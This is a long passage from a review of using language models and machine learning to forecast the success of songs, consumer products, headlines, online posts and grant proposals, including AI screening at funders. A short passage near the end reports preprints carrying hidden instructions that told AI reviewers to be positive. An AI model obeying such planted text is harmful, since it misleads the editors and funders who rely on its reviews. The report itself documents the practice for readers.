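On the test songs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual score for streams and 0.41 for likes. The paper compares 24 versions of the system but gives no simple baseline, though one can be worked out from the formula. If the percentiles are evenly spread, a forecaster who gave every song the average score would have a mean squared error of about 793. The system's error was 701 for streams, about 12% lower, and 662 for likes, about 17% lower. Assuming normally distributed values, a rank correlation of 0.35 means ordering roughly 62% of pairs correctly.

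Sound therefore contains a real but modest signal, some of which may not reflect musical appeal. Older songs have had longer to collect streams, and the researchers did not adjust for age beyond dropping songs less than two weeks old. Since the services' output changes as they release new versions, the network might partly detect when a song was made.

The system also predicts aesthetic scores for coherence, musicality, memorability, clarity and naturalness. The correlations were much higher than for popularity, between 0.73 and 0.75 for the best version. However, the aesthetic labels came from another model that had learned to imitate expert ratings, and that model's consistent output is easier to predict from the same recording than what thousands of people will play. Training the network on both tasks gave no better popularity forecasts than training it on popularity alone.

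Aesthetic scores may be more useful for predicting what one person prefers. Husain and Herremans took 1,259 votes in which a listener had compared two songs that different AI systems made from the same request, and used classifiers to guess the winner from the system's predictions. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.642 with the aesthetic scores and 0.614 without them. The AUC was 0.686 for instrumental music but only 0.560 for songs with vocals. The gain is small and comes from the best of five classifiers, but an improvement makes sense because a listener choosing between two unknown songs is in much the same position as a visitor to the Music Lab's independent world, whereas streams also depend on what other people have already played.

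### Language models as the audience

If success depends on how listeners influence one another, a forecaster might simulate a market of listeners instead of asking one model for a prediction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows why the results would be hard to trust. The researchers reran the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 simulated participants, each with an assigned age, background and taste in music. The 48 songs were new ones from Suno, so no model could have known them. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original experiment, some agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had.

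The agents followed the crowd much more than people had. The researchers measured how far each world's market shares moved from those of agents choosing independently. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted worlds predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did. Stronger models followed the crowd less. In the sorted worlds, GPT-5's shift was close to the human level, while that of the small Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large.

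The comparison with people is rough, since the original visitors heard the music, could play as many songs as they liked, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. But a company that used such agents to estimate the range of outcomes for a new single would probably see too many accidental hits, especially with a cheap model. The experiment also does not show whether people would like the songs that the agents recommended without seeing any counts.

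## Consumer products, headlines and online posts

Before launching a product, companies that sell shampoo or toothpaste usually pay survey panels to read a description of it and say whether they would buy it, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could replace the panel, using 57 surveys on ideas for personal care products with 9,300 American respondents in all. Two of the nine researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive.

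### Turning an answer into a rating

The model answered in place of each respondent. It received the person's age, income and other known details, saw the same product slide, and answered the question about buying. When asked for a number, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually gave 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had chosen 4 or 5. A 3 is a safe answer for almost any person and product, so the answers varied little across hundreds of simulated people. Most models also gave nearly every article 3* when grading research.

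The researchers then let the model answer in its own words, for example "I'd probably buy it". They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to compare the answer with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale. If the similarities are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58, the method subtracts the lowest from all five, leaving 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. It then rescales these to add up to 100%, so the answer counts as 8% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 32% of a 5. Without the subtraction, every answer would be spread almost evenly over the scale, because even opposite statements about buying something have similar embeddings.

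| How the model's rating was obtained | Share of retest correlation, GPT-4o | Share of retest correlation, Gemini | Match with human spread, GPT-4o | Match with human spread, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 5 | about 80% | about 80% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Free text, then rated by the same model | 85% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Free text, compared with reference sentences | 90% | about 90% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

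The match with the human spread is 1 when the two sets of ratings have the same distribution. The retest correlation measures how closely a survey's results would match those of a repeat. Nobody answered twice, so the researchers split each survey's respondents into random halves and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. They then divided the model's correlation with one half by the correlation between the halves. A result of 90% means the model predicted a small panel's ratings almost as well as a second small panel did.

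Maier and colleagues call the retest correlation the maximum attainable, but a better forecaster could exceed it, because random errors in both panels lower the correlation between them. If the two panels' results had a correlation of 0.64, someone who knew every product's true average would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either panel, or 125% of the supposed maximum.

A model can match the spread of human answers well but rank products poorly. When the researchers left out the personal details, Gemini gave nearly every product a 4 or 5. Its match with the human spread rose to 0.91, but its share of the retest correlation fell from 92% to 50%. The method also benefited from reference sentences that the researchers had adjusted by hand to suit these 57 surveys.

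Comparing text with reference sentences is less accurate than having a model rate the text directly. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the comparison gave exactly the right rating for 65% to 77% of 69 written answers with known ratings, while Claude and GPT-4o got 87% and 83% right when they rated the text directly. But in a larger experiment, the models' direct ratings had only about a quarter of the variance, even when one model rated another's answers.

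### Intentions and purchases

Purchase intent can differ from sales. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that people say they would pay more than they actually pay when choosing with real money. A model that perfectly reproduced survey answers would also reproduce this error. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to compare language models' ratings of new products with the products' sales after launch.

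Two studies come closer by using records of real purchases. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulation was least realistic for people who decided not to buy, so a company that tested a product this way would learn least about them.

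*TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) simulates shoppers who walk through a virtual shop and choose from images of its shelves. The mix of product categories they bought differed from real households' purchases by 0.017 to 0.018, on a measure where the households' own habits drifted by 0.012. This is weak evidence of forecasting, because the simulated shoppers started with the households' usual products and typical trip size. If the drift compares an earlier period with a later one, copying the households' earlier purchases would have been slightly more accurate than the simulation. The simulated response to price changes is more relevant, and it fell within the range that field studies have measured. Lee both developed and tested the platform, and the test covered products already on sale.

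### What a headline experiment isolates

Headlines allow a much stricter test, because publishers can try several on the same article at once. The news site Upworthy did this by randomly assigning visitors to different versions. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015, including how many visitors saw each version and how many clicked. In one test, a headline about New York's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, and one about Yoko Ono's campaign against gas drilling got 34 from 2,734.

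Only the headline can explain a systematic difference between versions. The article, the thumbnail and the rest of the page stay fixed, as *Linguistic effects on news headline success* explains, and chance decides which visitors see which version. One can write the log of the odds of a click as

log-odds = a + h

where a stands for everything the versions share, such as the article's appeal and the time of day, and h stands for the headline. Subtracting one version from another removes a. In the New York test the odds were 34/2,700 and 15/2,660, a ratio of 2.2, so the second headline's h was higher by about 0.80. For two films or two songs, a differs as well, and nobody can subtract it.

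Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that a caching fault had probably kept headlines from being randomly assigned to visitors between June 2013 and January 2014, which may affect 22% of the tests. Small samples also make many winners uncertain. In the New York test, a third headline got 19 clicks from 2,639 views, and its lead over the headline with 15 clicks could easily be luck.

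### Picking the winning headline

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (*LOLA*, 2024) asked models to predict which headline in each test got the most clicks. GPT-4 was right 38% to 40% of the time. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 12,000 other tests, was right 46.9% of the time, and a simple regression on embeddings did almost as well (46.3%). The paper gives 33% as the accuracy of random guessing, but the numbers of headlines it lists per test imply about 25%. Ye and colleagues concluded that models could not replace experiments.

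The models score much better in a successor, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, November 2026), partly because its task is easier. It uses only the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test, which leaves out the third of tests with no clear difference. Jung and An trained on tests from before October 2014 and scored on 2,892 later pairs.

| Forecaster | Correct on clear pairs |
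|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on embeddings | about 75% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

The same fine-tuned Qwen3-8B picked the best headline in a whole test only 46.1% of the time, about as often as Llama 3 in the earlier study. The two studies split the data differently, so this comparison is rough. As with citations, near ties make the task harder, and a whole test also has more headlines to choose from.

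Adding solved examples to the prompt did not make untrained models as accurate as trained ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% accuracy when its prompt included the ten most similar solved pairs. Part of the gap arises because untrained models misjudge what readers respond to. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen model preferred them, and Opus 5.5 underestimated the penalty by more than half. Jung and An's *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) reports that the models' uncorrected answers recovered 39% of the real effect across 417 tests where only one of two headlines asked a question.

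Leakage probably does not explain the trained models' lead. Although the archive is public, the untrained Qwen model could complete only 0.17% of headlines from their first half, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. A larger doubt is whether the trained models would do as well on other publishers' headlines, since the test headlines came from the same publisher as the training headlines and were often written in the same style. In *Anticipating Attention*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde used hundreds of thousands of tests from hundreds of publishers, and their model did only modestly better than a baseline.

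There is little evidence on how models compare with people. Ye and colleagues showed undergraduates pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates and had them pick the one they found more attractive. Their choices matched the clicks no better than guessing, but the students were not forecasting what others would click. Chartbeat, which sells headline tests, reports in *The Enhanced Art of Writing Headlines* that editors' first-choice headline was the right one for 38% of stories. That figure is hard to judge without the number of alternatives, since 38% is worse than guessing between two headlines and better than guessing among four. No study appears to have given editors and models the same headlines.

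A forecast can also reduce the number of clicks lost during an experiment. The system that Ye and colleagues built treats a predicted click rate of 1% as if 1,000 people had already seen the headline and 10 had clicked. It then sends more visitors to the headlines that look best and corrects the forecast as real clicks arrive. In simulations on the archive, it earned 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary test when there were few visitors. With many visitors, it earned 4% to 5% more than relying on the model alone.

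### Simulated readers and advert tests

Many companies simulate an audience instead of asking a model for one forecast. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten invented readers of different ages and backgrounds with a single "generic reader" on 188 Upworthy headline tests with clear winners. Each approach rated every headline 30 times. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winner 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%.

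Personal details had helped in the toothpaste surveys, where they described the actual respondents. Upworthy's archive contains no information about its readers, so Maiorano's ten profiles were only loosely based on the social media users of the time. That may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

Two teams at Amazon built simulated customers from real shopping records. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, used theirs to predict the winners of 40 tests of marketing designs, 20 measured by clicks and 20 by subscriptions. When each simulated customer rated the two versions separately, the predictions were right in 40% of the click tests and 45% of the subscription tests. When each customer saw both versions together, the predictions were right in 75% and 80%. The researchers had started with more than 90 tests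 and kept those with a fairly certain result.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, included tests with uncertain results. Their simulation got the direction right in 70% of 67 tests, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would win. The real tests were so noisy that a rerun would agree with the original on direction only 69% of the time, so 70% is about as high as one could expect. Hut and Masoero still do not count this as clear evidence of skill, because the simulated customers also tended to favour the new version. The simulated effects were also far too large. A correction based on customers' earlier behaviour cut the squared error about 77-fold on 16 tests, but mainly by shrinking the effects, which does little to help a company choose the better version.

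### Posts and memes

Most online posts are never part of an experiment. Jung and An repeated their comparison on other records of what people did, and the model they prompted was a Claude Sonnet model. For news and watch time, the models also received the person's reading or viewing history.

| Behaviour | Guessing | Model asked | Qwen3-8B trained on that behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per view of short videos, from title and frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
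| Choice of news article | 21.8% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time of short videos | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

Training helped most with likes, although predictions based only on video length would have been right 68.6% of the time, more often than Sonnet's. On news, asking the model and training it worked equally well in a larger sample. Watch time depends on what happens in the video, and the models had little text to work from.

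Even the likes may reflect who posted a video and whom the platform showed it to. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) show how much such factors matter on Reddit. They followed 46,578 memes in 25 communities and labelled about 5% as viral. They used Gemini to describe each meme's image, text and topic, and trained a classifier on those descriptions and on data about the author, the community and the early votes. They tested it on memes posted after those in the training data.

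The main score, PR AUC, is roughly the average precision (the share of picks that went viral) as the list of picks grows to include every viral meme. Random guessing would score about 0.05, the share of all memes that went viral. Predictions from content alone scored 0.13, and models trained directly on the images and text did no better. With all the data, the score was 0.43 after 30 minutes, 0.65 after two hours and 0.80 after seven.

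The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. The data on author and community, which scored 0.35 alone, included how long a post had stayed in Reddit's list of new posts, which depends on early votes. The definition of viral also divided votes by the size of the community and gave some weight to how fast the votes arrived, so some of the inputs were also used to calculate the label. No one asked a frontier model to look at a meme and forecast its success.

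Knowing the public's current interests seems to add little to forecasts of which posts will go viral. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 788,873 Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023, counting roughly the top tenth in each community as viral. A model given the post's text, community and posting time had a PR AUC of 0.343, against 0.097 for guessing. Adding the year raised it to 0.355, and adding the topics that had surged on Wikipedia in the previous week raised it only to 0.358. The score is higher than for memes partly because viral posts were twice as common and the model knew the community. The posts were also split into training and test sets at random, so the model could learn from later items than those it was tested on, as in Lash and Zhao's film study.

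People often post the same image to the same community under different titles, which provides a rough substitute for an experiment. On a set of these reposts, Maiorano's ten invented readers picked the most approved title more often than the generic reader did, the reverse of the result on Upworthy. But the reposts went up at different times, so a title may have won because it was posted at a better time.

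## Using success forecasts to allocate attention and funding

A bad headline forecast loses a publisher some clicks, but a funder that rejects a proposal because of a bad forecast may prevent the research, and then nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong. Funders are trying such forecasts because they receive more applications than their reviewers can comfortably read. Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications grew by between 14%, for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, and 142%, for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon, the institute's director, thinks generative AI explains much of this growth, since it began soon after the launch of ChatGPT. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for British public research funding, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years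 while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. An application's chance of success therefore fell by more than 70%.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screen

The best-documented use of forecasts in grant selection is at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that gives about €25 million a year to biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which the Foundation tested in 2022 and adopted in 2023.

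Three small language models read the full text of each proposal. The Foundation trained them on earlier proposals and the scores peer reviewers gave them, so they forecast reviewers' opinions rather than scientific results. Each model places a proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 on the reviewers' scale of 1 to 8. If all three models place a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees look at it, and either can send it on to peer review. Peer reviewers then choose about 80 finalists, and panels interview them before awarding the grants.

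The 2025 figures below come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| | 2022 (test only) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Put back by the two reviewers | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Rejected before peer review | 86 | 63 | 76 |
| Share of proposals rejected this way | 16% | 13% | 11% |

In 2022 the models ran alongside the normal process without affecting it, so the Foundation could see whether the screen would have discarded any winning proposals. One proposal that the models flagged, and that both reviewers agreed to discard, won a grant. If about 30 of the 546 proposals won grants, as the programme's usual success rate suggests, discarding 86 at random would have lost about five winners. So the screen was probably better than chance, though one lost winner is too few to estimate its error rate.

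The human check looks weaker. None of the 30 proposals that the reviewers put back reached the final panels, and they missed the one that deserved saving. They also wanted to discard another eventual winner, which the models had not flagged and the Foundation had mixed in as a test. The reviewers worried that knowing about the flags would influence them. The Foundation replied that hiding the flags would force reviewers to assess every proposal fully, and that wrongly keeping a weak proposal does much less harm than wrongly discarding a good one.

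Cutting 11% of proposals would save only about 0.3% of the programme's funding, even if every selection cost fell in proportion to the number of proposals, because the whole selection process costs about 3% of that funding. Since 2023 the "la Caixa" Foundation has also been unable to observe how the discarded proposals would have done. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that applicants must be able to contest a removal, but the Foundation's guidelines for the 2026 call allow no appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage. If the AI screen counts as part of that stage, the Foundation does not meet its own staff's condition.

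### The CRANE call and UKRI's tests

CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, went further than "la Caixa" in 2026, when it offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the initial assessment, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking. The call gave no evidence of the AI tool's accuracy. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any person saw them. After a backlash, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

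*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how accurate such a tool might be on British proposals. The researchers scored 2,267 applications from 2023, submitted to two UKRI research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications in a secure environment without internet access, so they used small and medium-sized open models. Gemma 3 27B did best. The table shows its average results over four funding calls.

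| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Gemma and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Gemma and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |
| Gemma and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Gemma and the panel members' average | 0.17 |

Gemma was nearly as good as an additional reviewer but much worse than a panel member. Panel members saw the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. Gemma also read only two sections of each application, and a stronger model with the full text might do better.

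A funder who used Gemma's scores to choose between two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, rejecting the lower-scoring half at this accuracy would remove nearly a third of the proposals that reviewers would place in their top tenth, compared with half if the rejections were random.

From October 2026 UKRI is adopting eight measures to speed up its decisions while keeping human judgement central. One is a trial with the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, to compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The trial needs protection against leakage, because UKRI publishes summaries only of the projects it funds, and a model could recognise the successful applications from them.

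A review for UKRI by the Innovation Research Caucus (2025) supports using AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening, but not for peer review or final decisions. This boundary is hard to maintain in practice, because a rejection at pre-screening is a final decision for that applicant.

### Other funders, conferences and investors

US federal funders restrict the use of AI in review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public biomedical research in the United States, has banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. The National Science Foundation told reviewers in 2023 not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. But overload has changed how people review. With more than 35,000 applications under review for one round, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) limits discussion in most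 meetings to 30–35% of applications, down from the usual level of about 50%. Reviewers vote the rest into a middle third, which can still receive funding, and a lowest third, which they mark as not competitive.

Britain's next national assessment of university research, REF 2029, will again rely on expert panels, and Thelwall and colleagues note that British academics are reluctant to let AI evaluate them. Arts Council England's staff will also keep assessing applications, according to Museums and Heritage's *Should you use AI in Arts Council England grant applications?*. Using AI to check formal requirements is less contentious. MIT Solve's *The future of grant making* found in a test that a GPT-4 screener was most reliable on basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities.

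Two machine-learning conferences have used AI in reviewing without letting it choose papers or testing whether it could forecast which ones would matter. For the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a model suggested improvements to vague or mistaken comments in reviews. In a randomised trial of about 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review, without a score or recommendation, to submissions for its 2026 conference. Authors and reviewers surveyed afterwards preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy.

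Investors disclose the least. EQT, a Swedish investment firm, has long used a system called Motherbrain to rank startups for its staff to contact, and credits it with finding several investments. Those investments don't show how many the staff would have found without the system, or how many good companies the ranking left out. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners* reports that universities, public funders and venture capitalists were still considering how machines could identify breakthrough research, and that some hoped the technology could help researchers who hesitate to commercialize their work.

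### What a funder gains by choosing on a forecast

Suppose a funder supports the top 10% of proposals according to some score. If the score and the quality of the work both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, a proposal whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. The top 10% of scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so

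average gain in quality = 1.755r

Now assume, for illustration, that a success forecast correlates at 0.6 with impact, that impact correlates at 0.5 with quality, and that the forecast contains no other information about quality. Then r = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the average gain is 0.53 standard deviations. The table compares this with a score designed to measure quality directly, with an assumed r of 0.4.

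| How the funder picks 10% | Assumed r with quality | Average gain in quality | Picks that are in the true top 10% for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Success forecast | 0.3 | 0.53 | 22% |
| Direct quality score | 0.4 | 0.70 | 27% |
| Perfect impact forecast | 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |

Selecting by the direct score raises average quality by a third more than selecting by the forecast, even though the direct score's correlation with quality (0.4) is lower than the forecast's correlation with impact (0.6). The forecast would need a correlation of 0.8 with impact to match that gain. A funder that wants impact would still do better with the forecast, which raises average impact by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for the direct score if it predicts impact only through quality.

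Using both scores helps only if their errors differ. If the two scores are related only through quality, the best weighted combination gains 0.83. If their correlation is 0.6, as might happen when one model produces both from the same abstract, the combination gains 0.71, almost the same as the direct score alone.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A grant improves a researcher's chances of producing cited work and winning further grants, so a forecast used to allocate funding can create some of the success it predicted. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch scientists whose review scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further research funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often.

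A forecast can influence careers without determining how they turn out. In a 2019 study of junior applicants to the NIH, Wang, Jones and Wang found that those who narrowly missed funding were more likely to leave the system than those who narrowly won it, but that those who stayed later published more influential work than the narrow winners. Rejection may have removed some weaker scientists, but the researchers concluded that this did not fully explain the result. Similarly, songs in the Music Lab experiment could regain some popularity after listeners were shown false download counts.

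At "la Caixa", the training data could create a feedback loop. The Foundation retrains its models each year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect proposals discarded by the screen to become examples of the bottom class, although no peer reviewer has scored them. If the models wrongly flag some type of proposal and the two reviewers agree, next year's models will learn that such proposals are weak. The Foundation relies on its human experts to check these data, but the same experts approved the removals.

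### Writing for the scorer

Authors will tailor their writing to whatever system evaluates it, and publishing the criteria or giving helpful feedback encourages this. The "la Caixa" Foundation's system charts how each section of a proposal raises or lowers its score. The Foundation hopes eventually to share such explanations with applicants, who could then revise the text to score higher without improving the project. There have also been cruder attempts to influence scores. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

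Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the risk small, because a nonsensical proposal that got past the models would still fail in peer review. That argument holds when the models only screen out weak proposals, although the screen no longer saves any reviewing if most applicants learn to pass it. The argument is weaker when the model's score also decides who gets funded. In the selection example, if applicants' rewriting cut the forecast's r from 0.3 to 0.2, the average gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.35, even if the ranking looked as orderly as before.

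Applicants already use AI to write for human reviewers. Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) reports an analysis of thousands of American applications, including some confidential rejected ones. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would refuse applications substantially developed by AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Wilsdon and co-author Rees consider such bans impossible to enforce and want funders to judge research teams and their previous work more than the written proposal. A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, but relying on it favours people who have already had funding, much as the startup forecasts favoured founders from famous universities.

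### Many funders with one model

A good proposal that one funder wrongly rejects can still succeed with another. Suppose each of three funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their errors are independent, all three reject it 2.7% of the time. If they all give the same text to the same model, the chance that all three reject it could approach 30%. Models from one family gave very similar rankings in the Kickstarter contest, so using different versions of one company's model might do little to prevent shared errors.

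Using three models can add little to the judgment of one. In the 2022 test at "la Caixa", at least one model flagged 216 proposals, at least two flagged 160 and all three flagged 116. Each model flagged 164 on average, or 30% of the proposals. If their judgments had been independent, all three would have agreed on only about 15. Some of this agreement must come from real weaknesses that any careful reader would notice. But the Foundation trained all three models on the same proposals and scores, and two of them are versions of one base model, so it is impossible to tell from the agreement alone how much of it is shared error.

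Human panels share errors too, because reviewers in one field read the same journals and follow the same fashions. Participants in the "la Caixa" workshop worried that a small group of evaluators, returning every year, would pass its biases on to the models. But a model can spread its errors more widely than any group of reviewers, since it can serve every panel in the world in the same week.

### Unusual work

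Both 2022 winners that the "la Caixa" reviewers would have discarded were largely different from the projects that usually succeed in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that the models, which compare a proposal with earlier ones, may flag a good proposal for being too innovative. A Canadian expert panel similarly warned in the Council of Canadian Academies' *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022) that AI could spot high-impact trends but miss emerging opportunities.

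Another weakness of citation forecasts is that their labels come from the first few years after publication. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied papers from 2001 that cited new combinations of journals. The most novel papers were more likely than others to eventually be among the top 1% most cited, but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years. A model trained on early citations would learn to underrate such papers.

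Grant review can also disadvantage neglected subjects before any paper exists. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two projects on AI-driven news. One studies a language with few speakers and no established dataset, while the other studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could fairly call the English project more feasible. But if feasibility decides every competition, the first language will stay poorly studied because it has little earlier research to build on.

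That example is about human panels, and reviewers do penalise novelty. When Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals, the most novel ones got lower scores. A model trained on such scores could penalise novelty as much as the reviewers did, but no more. Whether current models penalise novelty more than people do remains untested, and the two "la Caixa" cases don't answer the question, since people missed both.

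### How good the panels are

Forecasts only need to beat the process they would replace, and that process is noisy. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more similar than their ratings of different applications. All 25 had won funding at some point, so they were harder to tell apart than an ordinary mix, which would show somewhat more agreement.

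At the "la Caixa" Foundation, the average finalist in 2020 moved 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's. Two random orderings of 12 projects would differ by 3.97 places on average. The large shift could be because the interviews reveal a great deal that the written proposals don't, as the Foundation believes, or because the final choice among strong candidates is close to arbitrary.

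NIH peer-review scores do help predict a project's later impact. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after adjusting for applicants' records and institutions. Citations and patents measure impact, and some of the association might reflect reviewers' knowledge of which applicants attract attention. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores hardly predicted productivity among the best-scored 20% of applications. Reviewers could separate strong proposals from weaker ones but had little ability to rank the strong ones, and most funding decisions are choices among strong proposals.

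Panels are also expensive and have their own biases. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers in the United States, Britain and China spend time worth over $2 billion a year on peer review. Thelwall and colleagues point to evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals in areas they know well, which gives an advantage to proposals that no specialist reads. A model can provide extra readings for little money, but people can also save time in other ways. In UK trials of distributed peer review, where applicants assess one another's proposals, decisions came 53% to 65% faster than in typical UKRI calls.

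### Lotteries, reserved places and public records

If nobody can rank the strongest proposals reliably, a funder can draw lots among them. In the selection example, suppose the funder accepts the top 5% outright and fills the other half of its places by lottery from the next 10%. The winners' average score falls from 1.755 to 1.68, which reduces the gain in quality at r = 0.3 only from 0.53 to 0.50. Authors then have less reason to polish a proposal for a tiny advantage, and a proposal that one model slightly underrates still has a chance of being funded.

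A lottery also lets funders measure the effect of funding. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so any later gap in their output is due to the money. When funders instead choose applicants by forecast, the gap may also reflect the forecast's accuracy in picking stronger applicants.

Several funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants, the Swiss National Science Foundation does so when proposals are too close to separate, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have run trials. The Research on Research Institute has catalogued such trials (Stafford, 2026). In a survey of New Zealand applicants published in 2020, 63% favoured the lottery for Explorer Grants and 40% for other grants. These lotteries choose among proposals that people have judged good enough. The evaluators at "la Caixa" suggested a lottery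 straight after the AI screen, but the Foundation declined because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review after the screen are still immature.

Lotteries among near-equals don't help work that a model scores far too low, but a funder can reserve some places for low-scored proposals. If it gives one place in ten to a random draw from everything outside the top 9%, the gain in the example falls from 0.53 to 0.48. In return, the funder learns how some of the work it would have rejected turns out, which it can't observe if it follows the model's scores. This evidence would build up slowly, since a call with 20 grants would yield two such cases a year. Funders could pool their results, or let people choose the exceptions instead of drawing them at random. Denmark's Villum Foundation lets a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal that others dislike. The "la Caixa" rule is a milder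 version, in which one reviewer with doubts about rejecting a proposal can save it. Trattner and LaRosa propose support for worthwhile questions that can't yet support a competitive application.

Funders can also test forecasts before acting on them, as "la Caixa" did in 2022. Stafford describes a current UKRI-led experiment in which agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed while the normal process runs unchanged. An AI model could make the same predictions about the same proposals, and the funder could publish both sets, with their errors, once the awards are known. UKRI's retrospective trial is faster, but it measures only whether a model agrees with past panels, so a model would score higher for repeating their mistakes.
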